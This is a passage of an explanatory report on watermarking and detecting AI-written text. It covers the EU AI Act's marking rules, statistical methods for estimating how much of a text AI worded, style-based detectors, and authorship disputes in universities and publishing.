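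The problem is harder when one company's model runs inside another company's product. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) encourages model companies to build the watermark into the model, so that businesses using it don't each need their own. But the model company may know little about what those businesses' customers are trying to do.

The exceptions remove a provider's duty to mark exempt text, but they do not forbid marking it. Anthropic, for one, marks translations. In the example of 1,000 essays, about half of the 281 flags were for translations of students' own drafts. An examiner who assumed that the law required the provider to mark every flagged essay would be wrong about roughly half of them.

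If the provider left translations unmarked, the share of flagged essays that AI composed would double. But a student could then have Claude compose an essay in German and translate it into English in a separate conversation. The translation would carry no new mark and little or none of the old one. This is a good reason to mark translations even though the law doesn't require it.

It is less clear whether a mark on an exempt text counts as an error under the Act. Article 50(2) requires marking to be reliable, which the European Commission takes to include distinguishing "AI-generated or manipulated content from other content". If an exempt translation is "other content", a detector that flags it fails the legal test, even though it has correctly found a watermark. But the translation may still count as AI-generated, with the exception only removing the duty to mark it. This second reading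 seems stronger, because the Commission calls exempt translations "AI-generated".

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply with Article 50(2). Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while others must prove that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, the Commission (2026) had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI were not on the list, but Article 50(2) still applies to systems they offer in the EU.

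Under the Code, most content needs both a watermark and a signed note in the file's metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. A Word document or PDF from a chatbot should have both, but copying its text into a new document doesn't copy the note.

Bontcheva and colleagues exempt "very short text" from watermarking, but require a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. They acknowledge that the watermark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, in which Bontcheva says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. According to the summary, major providers took part in discussions about the limit. A text just over the limit may therefore still be too short for a detector to be reliable. At a match rate of 60%, a 200-token text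 written entirely by AI would score only 2.8 on average.

The guidelines list summaries among the outputs that need a mark, but the Code lets a signatory leave a text as short as the student's 150-token summary without a watermark. The summary may get one anyway, because a model that watermarks as it writes has to start before it is clear whether the answer will pass 200 tokens.

#### Who may test a text

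The guidelines require providers to make detection available to the people who may encounter the content. For plain text, the Code lets providers limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until better detectors become standard. It allows this because detectors "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". These groups must have free access.

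The restriction could prevent some people from drawing hasty conclusions, but it also gives a university access that an accused student may lack. The Code requires the detector to provide, on request, a digitally signed copy of the result with the time of the test and a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the exact text. If the university shares that copy, the student can at least check which version of the essay the university tested.

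#### What the result must say

Bontcheva and colleagues require detection results that ordinary people can easily understand. Where technically feasible, companies must show whether each result comes from a watermark, metadata or another technique. They can choose whether to show how much of a text AI produced or changed, and where. A detector can therefore comply even if its only positive result is "AI-generated or manipulated".

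That answer is easy to read, but an examiner who sees it beside the historian's thesis may notice "generated" and overlook "manipulated". The Code counts a system as effective only if people can understand what its results mean, and suggests testing this with panels of users. Testers could include examiners on such a panel and ask them whether a flagged thesis might be a translation of the student's own work.

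Signatories must also measure how accurately their detectors tell their own systems' output from other content. The tests must cover texts of different lengths, subjects and kinds. The Code doesn't specifically ask for separate results for human drafts that AI has proofread, rewritten or translated, although examiners need those figures most. A company could report a low error rate on untouched human essays without revealing how often its detector flags essays that AI has proofread.

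The Code also requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal that tells people which detector to use. A teacher with access could then check an essay for more than one company's watermark without guessing which model the student used. A missing mark would be somewhat better evidence than before that no signatory's model was involved, but the student could still have edited the text or used a model without a watermark.

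### Labels that readers can see

Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations and professionals that use AI systems in their work. When they publish text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, they must tell readers if AI generated or manipulated it. A watermark doesn't satisfy this duty, because readers must be able to see the disclosure without a special tool.

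A text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission takes review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and at least checks the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text.

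A newspaper article that Claude composed can therefore appear without a label if an editor has checked it properly, although a detector might find a strong watermark in it. Finding a watermark in an unlabelled article wouldn't show that the newspaper skipped the check or broke the law. A self-published AI book on climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. An AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't need one, because it isn't meant to inform the public.

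The Commission says the review exception covers, for example, an AI translation of a human-written article if a person has reviewed the translation. This implies that an unreviewed AI translation of an article on a matter of public interest needs a label, even though the AI company has no duty to watermark it.

Article 50 places neither duty on a student who hands in an essay. Article 50(2) applies to the AI company, and the other duty applies only to published text, which doesn't include an essay that only a teacher reads. Whether the student must disclose her use of AI depends on the university's rules.

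### Dates and enforcement

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the delay did not cover the other transparency duties, such as labelling. An essay from October could therefore come from an older system that did not yet have to mark its output. AI text generated before 2 August does not need a mark added later, but it needs a label if someone publishes it after that date and Article 50(4) applies.

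A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That includes Anthropic's Claude app, but national authorities would generally supervise another company's writing assistant that runs on Claude. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach of Article 50. For example, a student could complain about an AI company's misleading detector, but could not appeal a grade this way.

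Enforcement has just begun. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 2 December, describes Poland's new AI office as the EU's first national enforcement body of this kind. The office opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines. According to the report, common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished. By early December, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or a formal case over missing marks in text.

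## Measuring how much of a text AI worded

The EU Code lets companies go beyond a yes-or-no result and show how much of a text AI worded, and where. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest keeping these details from some users because they may confuse the public. OpenAI's detector doesn't show how much of a text AI worded or which parts.

Estimating what share of a text's tokens a model chose could distinguish a thesis that AI polished from one that AI worded entirely. Finding the watermarked passages is a separate task, which could reveal a single pasted paragraph in an essay that the student otherwise wrote.

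### Why a count of matches can't give the share

Suppose a 1,000-token essay has 580 green tokens, where chance would give 500. If 70% of AI-chosen tokens are green, AI chose 40% of the essay. If 60% are green, it chose 80%, and if 58% are green, it chose all of it. A small surplus of green tokens may therefore mean that the model chose few of the words, or that it chose many but had little freedom in choosing them.

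Li, Wen and colleagues prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) that nobody can recover the share of a text that AI worded from green and red tokens alone if the match rate of the AI wording is unknown. More text doesn't help, because it only makes the 58% figure more precise, and 58% fits all three explanations.

The count does set a minimum. With half the vocabulary green and a boost of 2, at most 88% of AI-chosen tokens are green on average. Leaving random variation aside, AI must therefore have chosen at least 21% of the essay's tokens. The true share could be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

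### Estimating the share from low numbers

Aaronson's watermark provides more information, because each token has a number u between 0 and 1 instead of a colour. In unmarked text, 10% of tokens have a u below 0.1. When a watermarked model chooses between two equally likely tokens, it picks the one with the higher u, so the chosen token's u is below 0.1 only if both are, which happens 1% of the time.

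Low numbers therefore come mostly from tokens without a watermark signal. If a 1,000-token essay has 60 tokens with numbers below 0.1, and an unwatermarked essay of the same length would have about 100, then roughly 60% of the essay's tokens carry no signal and 40% carry one.

This simple estimate tends to be too low, because predictable AI-chosen words look like human ones. If the model gives a word a probability of 99%, its u falls below 0.1 about 9.7% of the time. A lower cut-off reduces the error but leaves fewer tokens to count. At a cut-off of 0.001, only one token in the whole essay would be expected to fall below it by chance.

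To correct the estimate, Li and colleagues have a comparable public model write fully watermarked text and count the low numbers in it. The formula becomes

share = (low numbers expected by chance − low numbers in the essay) / (low numbers expected by chance − low numbers in fully marked text)

If the fully marked text has 20 low numbers per 1,000 tokens, the essay's share is (100 − 60) / (100 − 20), or 50%. If it has 50, the share is 80%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the reference text's entropy matches that of the AI wording in the essay, which is unknown. An examiner who used lively stories as the reference for a dry lab report would underestimate the AI share.

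The most accurate version uses every token's number, not only the low ones. It gives the most weight to values whose frequency differs most between marked and unmarked text. The best weights depend on the share being estimated, so the method solves for a share that, when used to set the weights, gives the same share as the estimate. Li and colleagues prove that, given good reference text, no method that uses only these numbers can do much better in the worst case.

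The method also assumes that the model never gives a single token a probability of exactly 100%. Some common settings break this assumption by discarding all but the most likely tokens, which sometimes leaves only one. The study covered only Aaronson's watermark, the green list and inverse transform, so its results don't show how well anyone could estimate the AI-worded share of a text watermarked with SynthID-Text.

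### How far off the estimates are

In a simulation of Aaronson's watermark with a million tokens per mixture, the best method was off by an average of 0.11 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the simple estimate. Because random error shrinks with the square root of length, the best method would be off by about 3.5 points on a 1,000-token essay, even with well-matched reference text.

Li and colleagues also had three public models continue 500 news articles by 500 tokens each, switching the watermark on and off at random from token to token. At a temperature of 1, the best method's average error was 0.4 to 0.5 points. They presumably pooled the articles, since the errors are so small. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes the wording more predictable, the error rose to between 2.6 and 7.5 points. It was largest for Llama 3.1, the newest of the three models, where the simple estimate did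 slightly better.

They then changed fully marked texts at random. The best method was off by 0.1 points when they replaced tokens, by up to 0.8 when they inserted tokens, and by 3.8 to 6.6 when they deleted tokens. But people don't revise at random. The method assumes that every token is equally likely to have kept its signal, and the paper warns that this may not hold if editors revise the openings of paragraphs more heavily than the rest.

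These errors are relative to the share of tokens with an intact signal, which can be well below the share that AI chose. For the earlier AI essay with 50 scattered synonym swaps, a perfect estimate would be 77%, even though AI chose 95% of the wording.

*Robust Watermark Detection and Efficient Proportion Estimation for Human-Edited Watermarked Text* (Li, 2025), a set of conference slides, lists measuring "LLMs' intellectual contribution" as an application, but the estimate can't measure that. With suitable reference text, it could correctly put the historian's translated thesis near 100%, even though she did all the research. It would be near zero for a student who wrote her own sentences from Claude's outline.

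The longer paper suggests that an institution might allow 10% AI content in a legal brief and 50% in homework. Such limits make sense for AI wording but would be a poor way to limit AI's influence on the argument. The paper acknowledges that the same 10% can matter much more in one context than in another.

### Finding the marked passages

In an earlier example, 200 marked tokens scored 5.7 on their own but only 1.7 inside a text of 2,200 tokens. A detector could find them by testing every possible passage, but a text of that length has about 2.4 million passages, counting every combination of start and end points. Even if none of the text carried a watermark, around 75 of those passages would score above 4 by chance, on average, so the search needs a stricter threshold than a single test.

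Testing every passage is also slow, because doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) describes WISER, a method whose work only doubles when the text doubles in length. WISER divides the text into blocks, finds those with raised scores and discards the ones that are probably false alarms. It then searches near the remaining blocks for the exact start and end of each marked passage. In the paper's experiments, WISER was faster and more accurate than earlier methods.

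WISER needs marked passages to have a clearly higher average score than the rest. With Aaronson's watermark, unmarked tokens average 1, and marked tokens average at least 1.5 if the model gave no candidate a probability above 50%. In names, quotations and formulas, the model often gives one candidate a higher probability than that. A passage that AI wrote in full can therefore seem to have a human-written gap where it quotes a law.

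*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) tries to allow for such differences by estimating how predictable each token was, using the text before it in place of the missing prompt. This might help an examiner recognise that a gap is a quotation. It would help less with a proofread draft, where a word may have been predictable only because the model was copying it from the draft.

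Scattered edits are much harder to locate than pasted paragraphs. Suppose AI chose half the tokens in an essay, and 70% of those match the key. A match at any one token raises the chance that AI chose it from 50% to only 58%. A detector can therefore provide strong evidence that AI chose many of the essay's words without identifying which ones. Li and colleagues tested a method that labels every token as marked or unmarked. Under Aaronson's watermark, its estimates of the share of marked tokens were off by 8 to 28 percentage points on average.

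Even knowing exactly which words an AI chose would not always separate a person's work from the model's. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes texts in which a person and a model write separate paragraphs from texts in which a model rewrites a person's sentences. In a rewritten sentence, the idea comes from the person and the words from the model, so neither "human-written" nor "AI-written" fully describes the sentence.

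### Comparing an essay with permitted AI use

A teacher may only need to know whether an essay has a stronger watermark than permitted AI use leaves, not how much of the essay AI worded. In their classroom experiments, Xie and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, which relies on past examples and doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution.

The teacher collects past essays by students who followed the rules. Essays from before chatbots also work if the teacher has a model apply the permitted edit to them. Each new essay then gets the value

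(1 + past essays with at least as strong a mark) / (1 + all past essays)

To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the teacher flags an essay if this value is 0.05 or less. A false positive means flagging a student who used AI only as permitted. With 200 past essays, the teacher flags a new one if at most nine of them have a mark at least as strong. With 30, the new essay must have a stronger mark than all of them. With 18 or fewer, the value is always above 0.05, so the teacher can't flag anyone.

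In one simulated class where the teacher had 50 past essays, the method flagged 4.7% of the students who had used only the permitted grammar correction (48 of 1,024). This is consistent with the method's guaranteed error rate, but it is high for an accusation of cheating. In a course of 100 students who all followed the rules, a teacher should expect to flag up to five. Xie and colleagues recommend using the result alongside other evidence.

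A small seminar may have too few essays on any one topic. For such classes, Xie and colleagues combine essays from many assignments and give each assignment the same weight, however many essays it has. In one test, this method flagged 8 of 185 permitted essays, but it can miss more violations when there are few past essays.

In a third simulation, Xie and colleagues tried to reduce the higher error rate for non-native speakers who had followed the grammar-only rule. They used only five past essays by non-native speakers to estimate how these writers' scores differed, then reweighted the comparison. One way of reweighting lowered the error rate from 12.7% to 6.4%, and another lowered it to 9.7%. Both still caught every essay that a model had substantially expanded.

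This approach avoids much of the entropy problem because it compares essays of similar length on similar topics. But it works only if the past essays resemble the new one. If a new model leaves a stronger watermark when it corrects grammar, students who follow the rules will appear to have cheated until the teacher updates the collection of past essays.

### Grading AI edits without a key

A classifier such as EditLens needs no watermark key, because it looks for signs of AI editing in the text itself. Several of its developers work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors.

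Thai and colleagues wrote or collected 303 editing instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive", and had commercial models apply them to human texts. They measured how much each result differed from the original, then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited text alone. The measured differences matched three experienced readers' judgments of which of two edits was heavier moderately well. In tests, EditLens correctly sorted 90.2% of texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated.

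*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) grades individual words. It estimates what share of the words AI changed and how much it changed them, then multiplies the two. A text gets 0.2 overall if AI lightly changed 80% of the words, with an average intensity of 0.25, or heavily changed 25% of them, with an average intensity of 0.8. Reporting the two figures separately distinguishes these cases. MixDetect ranks a random edited word above a random unedited one 88.5% of the time.

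These classifiers can pick up habits of style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But a person may also use those words often, and a new model may rarely use them. With a watermark, an examiner can calculate how often unmarked text would by chance score as high as the text in question. A classifier's error rates, by contrast, come only from the texts its developers tested, and may be quite different for a particular student's essays.

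Still, a classifier may help where a watermark can't. EditLens separated fully AI-generated texts from human-written and AI-edited ones with up to 96.4% accuracy. If it rated a clearly watermarked essay as edited, that would lend some support to a student's claim that she wrote a draft. The support would be weaker if AI had heavily rewritten the draft, because EditLens gives a text a higher score the more it differs from its original.

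Commercial products are starting to offer such grades. According to EdTech Chronicle, Pangram 3.0 can label sections of a text as lightly or moderately AI-assisted. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, said it can also show which parts a person wrote without AI.

### The best case for inferring AI authorship

The evidence that AI wrote a text is strongest when the text is long, the score is high and the circumstances make a human draft unlikely. Suppose a university releases an unseen exam question at 9:00, and a student submits a 4,000-token answer, about 3,000 words, at 9:10. The detector finds 2,790 matches, compared with 2,000 expected by chance, which gives a score of 25.

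The examiner has the same model answer the question 50 times, and on average 70% of the tokens in its unedited answers match the key. In the student's answer, 69.75% do. By the formula for mixed texts, AI chose about 99% of the wording, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the student's prompt led to freer prose, with a match rate of 72% before any editing, the estimate would fall to 90%.

The model could still have translated or rewritten a draft. The high match rate is some evidence against translation, since only about 53.5% of tokens matched in the German-to-English experiment, but other experiments produced stronger watermarks. The match rate is only weak evidence against a free rewrite, which may leave the model almost as much choice of words as writing from scratch.

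The short time makes it much less likely that the student wrote a draft herself. To write 3,000 words in ten minutes, she would have had to type 300 words a minute, which is faster than people normally speak, and she had not seen the question before. The examiner can reasonably conclude that the model composed the answer, though the student may have typed a few of her own ideas into the prompt.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Where it comes from |
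|---|---|---|
| AI chose some of the words | A score of 25 | Watermark |
| AI chose nearly all of them | Almost the same match rate as in unedited AI answers | Watermark and comparison answers |
| AI did not translate or rewrite a full draft | Ten minutes to answer an unseen question | Context |
| AI composed the answer | All of the above | Watermark and context |

The time alone would show that the student had not written the answer by hand, but it would not show that she had used AI, because a friend might have sent her text from a book. The watermark makes that explanation very unlikely. If she had been given three weeks to write the essay, its score would still be 25, but the examiner could no longer rule out a draft.

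A record of what the model did would be more direct evidence. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to note in a file's metadata what kind of changes their system made to existing content. If the historian's file carried a signed note that the model had translated the text, the note would support her account in a way that no watermark score could.

The Code also allows companies to keep logs of the text their systems produce. An examiner could compare a log with the submitted essay to see exactly which of the model's words a student had kept. But the Code limits these logs to the system's output, so they would not show whether the student had pasted in a draft of her own.

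## Disputes over papers, coursework and books

In October 2026, Santiago Schnell resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after news reports that an AI detector had flagged some of his published writing. He admitted that a language model had helped him write, but said it hadn't replaced his own "research, intellectual judgment or authorship". *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* (Palmer, 2026) describes two similar disputes. A student newspaper used the same detector to check an opinion piece by Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematician at Berkeley, and the detector rated it 33% AI-generated. She said she had used AI only to help edit the piece. Nicholas Polson, a statistician at the University of Chicago, admitted that a model had helped him write hundreds of papers in one year without clear disclosure, but said it had only enhanced his pursuit of original ideas.

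Pangram, the detector that flagged Schnell and Stankova, judges a text by its style and doesn't look for a watermark. They accepted that a model had worked on their wording but said that the thinking was their own, a defence that a watermark couldn't have tested either.

### What perfect detection would show about a paper

*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, Savulescu, Schuklenk and Porsdam Mann, 2026) argues that an editor would learn rather little from a detector even if it never made a mistake about whether a model had influenced a paper's wording. AI-influenced wording "may correlate poorly" with how much a person contributed intellectually. The argument covers authorship, credit, originality, responsibility and provenance, each of which can vary independently of the wording in a different way.

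Authorship of a scientific paper depends on more than who wrote the sentences. Rising Scholars, a site for researchers, summarises the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors as a substantial intellectual contribution, drafting or revising, final approval, and accountability. Someone who designs a study and revises a colleague's draft can meet all four. *Authorship Without Writing*, by Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, compares a researcher who uses a language model to a senior author, who may direct a project while junior colleagues write it up. In slides about that paper, Earp asks whether a person could be the senior author of a paper "without, herself, writing a single word".

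If the answer is yes, even a watermark that runs through a whole paper doesn't show that the paper names the wrong author. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because a senior author can ask a junior colleague what happened in the laboratory, and that colleague can be disciplined for lying. A researcher who relies on a model has to do more of the checking herself.

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote distinguishes five things that naming an author does: it allocates credit, identifies a speaker, helps readers judge credibility, makes someone accountable and supports a market in ideas. His own paper lists its writer, spokesperson and guarantor separately, although he fills all three roles.

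Cal Poly's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023) proposes deciding whether a model's contribution deserves credit by asking how much of it survives in the final product and whether a person would normally get credit for such work. A watermark can help a little with the first question, but only for wording. If a model suggests the key step in a proof and a mathematician writes it up in her own words, the most creditworthy contribution leaves no watermark. Having the model polish every paragraph of her introduction may leave a clear one, though a human copy editor would get a line of thanks at most for the same work.

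A watermark can be a misleading sign of originality. The least original text a model can produce, such as the sports report it recited from memory, may carry a weaker watermark than a new theorem written up in fluent AI prose. Reviewers judge originality by comparing a paper with earlier work, and the watermark key doesn't help them do that.

Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for a paper's claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false. Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, points out that journals often hide authors' names from reviewers because the names are irrelevant to a paper's merits. If a paper cites a study that doesn't exist, its guarantor is answerable whether she or Claude wrote the sentence.

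But a guarantor's promise is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Schuklenk reports that some authors now submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week, on widely different topics. From that rate alone, an editor might reasonably doubt that anyone has checked all the references. A watermark would show only that a model had helped with the wording.

The word "provenance" causes confusion because a watermark traces wording to a company's model, not ideas to the people who had them first. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Provenance Problem* that a researcher's ChatGPT draft may echo ideas from sources she has never encountered. She may then fail to cite someone without knowingly copying anyone. A watermark could give her or an editor a reason to search the literature again, but it wouldn't identify whose work to look for.

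Earp accepts that even imperfect evidence of AI involvement may help investigators looking into undisclosed use. He also reports a concern that commercial detection could give AI companies too much power in authorship disputes, which disinterested parties should settle. Watermarks make this concern more pressing because only the company, or someone it authorizes, can run the test that uses its key.

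### When the wording is the work

This reasoning doesn't apply when people care about a text's words at least as much as its ideas, as they often do. The AI rewrite of Dickens kept Scrooge's argument but lost his pun, which is the part readers remember. A novelist who supplies a plot and lets a model write the sentences has skipped much of a novelist's work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, takes this view. According to the former literary agent Doris Booth, it tells members that claiming authorship means "the words, thoughts, and imaginings are yours".

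The same holds for an exam in English composition, where the examiner is marking the student's sentences. It may also hold for some scholarship. In philosophy or literary criticism, a claim often depends on exact wording, and a writer may discover what she thinks only by trying to phrase it. Tawnya Means, a consultant on AI in higher education, told Palmer that people think of writing as "a window into someone's mind and soul". A reader who takes that view has reason to care about AI wording even if every idea in the paper is the author's.

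In these settings a detected mark is direct evidence on a question that matters. Earp's argument is mainly about academic publishing, so it can still hold despite this reply, but only for papers whose contribution doesn't lie in their prose. Even where the reply succeeds, a mark doesn't prove that a model wrote the whole work, since a long novel can score well above the threshold when a model chose a tenth of its words.

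At the other extreme, the work may be too short. A sonnet of about 150 tokens written entirely by AI would score 4.9 on average at a match rate of 70%, but only 2.4 at 60%. The EU Code doesn't require a watermark in a text that short. A poetry competition would therefore get less help from a watermark than a publisher of long novels, even though nearly everything in a poem depends on the wording.

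### What journals and conferences ask

Journals' rules mostly concern disclosure and responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises many academic publishers. According to Practical Ethics (2024), an Oxford philosophy blog, COPE says researchers may use AI if they explain in the manuscript how they used it, but an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The journal *Nature* had barred AI tools from authorship by January 2023.

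Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies the same reasoning to more capable AI systems that carry out research on their own, and denies them authorship because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The human scientists must oversee these systems, accurately disclose what they contributed, and answer questions about the research. One objection is that human co-authors in large collaborations often can't answer for the whole paper. That may be a reason to divide responsibility more carefully, but it doesn't make an AI system responsible for any of the work.

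Where authors must disclose AI use, a watermark is most useful for catching a specific false statement. If an author declares that her paper involved no AI and a reliable detector finds a mark, the declaration is probably wrong, though a co-author or language editor may have used the model without telling her. If she declares that Claude edited the English, a journal editor should expect to find the mark, and it doesn't show whether Claude did more than that.

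Some venues also limit what AI may do. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, allowed AI only for copy-editing in its 2026 track for position papers. It screened every submission with the AI detector Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) before peer review. Hijazi adds that the authors reportedly had no standard way to appeal.

The same rule would be hard to enforce with a watermark. Suppose a paper has 8,000 tokens, and 70% of the tokens a model chooses match the watermark. If the model only corrects the grammar and chooses 3% of the tokens, the average score is about 1.1. If it also polishes the style and chooses 20%, the average is about 7.2, far above a threshold of 4. Many people would call both edits copy-editing. The conference would have to decide how much polishing it allows, then set a threshold for papers of that length.

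Readers tend to infer too much from labels of this kind, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing. For example, a "peer reviewed" label shows that a journal had an article reviewed, but not whether the review was rigorous or the article's claims are true. James Cochran, who runs a university writing centre, similarly told Palmer that once people learn that AI had a part in a scholar's work, they doubt the scholar's expertise, "even if they just used AI to fix their commas".

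### Coursework

University staff who have written about watermarks since Anthropic's August announcement mostly advise against treating them as proof of cheating. In *Does ‘AI‑watermarking’ mean the party is over for cheating students?*, Bassett (2026), who directs academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, calls it unwise to rely on watermarks and wants universities to look for evidence of learning instead of policing AI use. Francis (2026), in *No, AI detection won’t save your pedagogy*, a guest column in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, argues that teachers will still need to redesign their assessments even with watermarks. The newsletter post *A watermark is not proof* says a mark can support a conversation with a student but should not by itself lead to an allegation, a lower grade or a disciplinary finding.

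These are individuals' recommendations. Formal university rules still mostly concern AI detectors in general, and they differ widely. The University of Glasgow's *Academic Judgement, Not Detection Software* tells staff never to rely on detection software in a misconduct investigation, and favours the judgement of teachers who know what their students can do. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* points instructors to a Pangram detector that the university provides, and asks them to tell students clearly if they plan to use it.

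Glasgow also warns staff not to upload students' work to outside systems, because this may breach data protection rules. A watermark detector could raise the same problem, because the AI company keeps the key and the university may have to send the essay to the company.

*More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster universities have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew with Turnitin, which is best known for its plagiarism checker but also sells AI detection. The decisions concern Turnitin's services as a whole, so they aren't judgments about watermarking.

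AI use is also so common that evidence of involvement may be of little help in judging any one student. Bassett cites a 2026 British survey in which 94% of undergraduates said they used AI in assessed work, and a Turnitin report that found some AI use in more than 53% of submissions from Australian students. Many of those uses, such as asking AI to explain a theory, would leave no watermark in the essay. But if a course allows AI editing and half the class uses it, a detected watermark doesn't identify the students who broke the rules.

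No public misconduct case appears to have depended on a text watermark by early December 2026. Few universities have had access to a watermark detector, and most of the watermarks are only months old. The closest comparison is a dispute at Adelphi University in New York over a different kind of detector. According to the legal site Mondaq, Turnitin gave a student's essay an AI score of 100%, and the university found that he had broken its code. He lost his internal appeals and sued. In January 2026 a New York court refused to dismiss his case and concluded that the university's finding had no merit because the university had not considered his evidence.

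That ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a watermark. A university could argue that a detector with a known key and a calculable error rate is better evidence than a style classifier, and it would be right about the claim that AI chose some of the words. But a student who says she wrote a draft in German and had AI translate it isn't disputing that claim, and a university that ignored her draft would repeat Adelphi's mistake.

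### The novel *Shy Girl*

In the best-known publishing dispute of 2026, both sides accept that AI may have been used on the text. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest publishing groups, released it in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Readers had been raising doubts about the prose for months. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one. The decision came a day after the *New York Times* presented the publisher with evidence that AI had generated the novel, according to The Washington Times (2026).

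Accounts differ on how certain Hachette was. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports strong suspicions and quotes Hachette's statement that it was committed to protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the *New York Times*, says the publisher had concluded that AI generated large portions of the book.

Ballard denies using AI. She told the *New York Times* that the writing was original, but that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without her knowledge. The Post (2026), a student newspaper, describes the same person as an editor she had hired and says the editing happened before Hachette acquired the book. Ballard said she was pursuing legal action. None of these reports establishes which account is true.

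The main public evidence is a Pangram score of 78%, which *The Post* takes to mean that the novel is 78% "AI generated or assisted". A Chinese report by 凤凰网科技, based on an article in *WIRED*, says that AI generated 78% of the text. The difference matters a great deal for Ballard because, if an editor used AI to reword her sentences, "assisted" could be accurate, while "generated" would suggest something she denies.

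In February 2025, neither Claude nor ChatGPT watermarked its text, so of the three big chatbots only Google's Gemini could have left a watermark. If the novel were 100,000 tokens long and a watermarked model had chosen 78% of them, the expected score at a match rate of 70% would be about 99. That would be overwhelming evidence of AI wording, but the score would be the same whether Ballard had a model write the chapters or an editor had a model rewrite them, because a watermark doesn't identify the person who used the model or the draft that went into it.

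An older version of the manuscript could have told the two accounts apart, as the table shows.

| What happened | Published text | Manuscript before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The author had a watermarked model write much of the novel | Marked | Marked |
| An editor ran the author's own prose through a watermarked model | Marked | Unmarked |
| Nobody used AI and the style detector was wrong | Unmarked | Unmarked |

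A strong watermark in the file that Ballard sent to the editor would have been strong evidence against her account. An unmarked file with the same scenes in different words would have supported her account, especially if an email showed when she sent the file. But the file would not have proved her account, because an earlier draft could have come from a model without a watermark.

A publisher might care about the wording under either account. Because US copyright covers only human work, the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, according to Booth. If a model chose most of a novel's sentences, the publisher may be buying a weaker right to stop others from copying them. A watermark would be relevant to that commercial question, but it wouldn't help decide whether Ballard had deceived anyone.

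### Drafts and version history

After the *Shy Girl* cancellation, the book industry researcher Rachel Noorda asked Publishers Weekly how authors who hadn't used AI would prove that their writing was human. Two other novelists who lost deals over suspected AI use have since pointed to their drafts.

In July 2026, Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, had a two-book contract reportedly worth $2.4 million after 14 publishers bid for his crime novel. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), his agents withdrew the manuscript later that month. They said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use, and indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade responded that the story, characters and voice were his own, and cited time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages as evidence.

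Kathryn O'Connor Mertens faced a similar accusation over her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she also denies it, and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote the book. Kathleen Schmidt reprinted on Substack a letter in which the novelist's agent confirms receiving eleven drafts and a notebook of plotting plans, but says that a "significant question-mark" remained. Schmidt notes that two other AI detectors hadn't flagged the novel, and asks why Pangram did.

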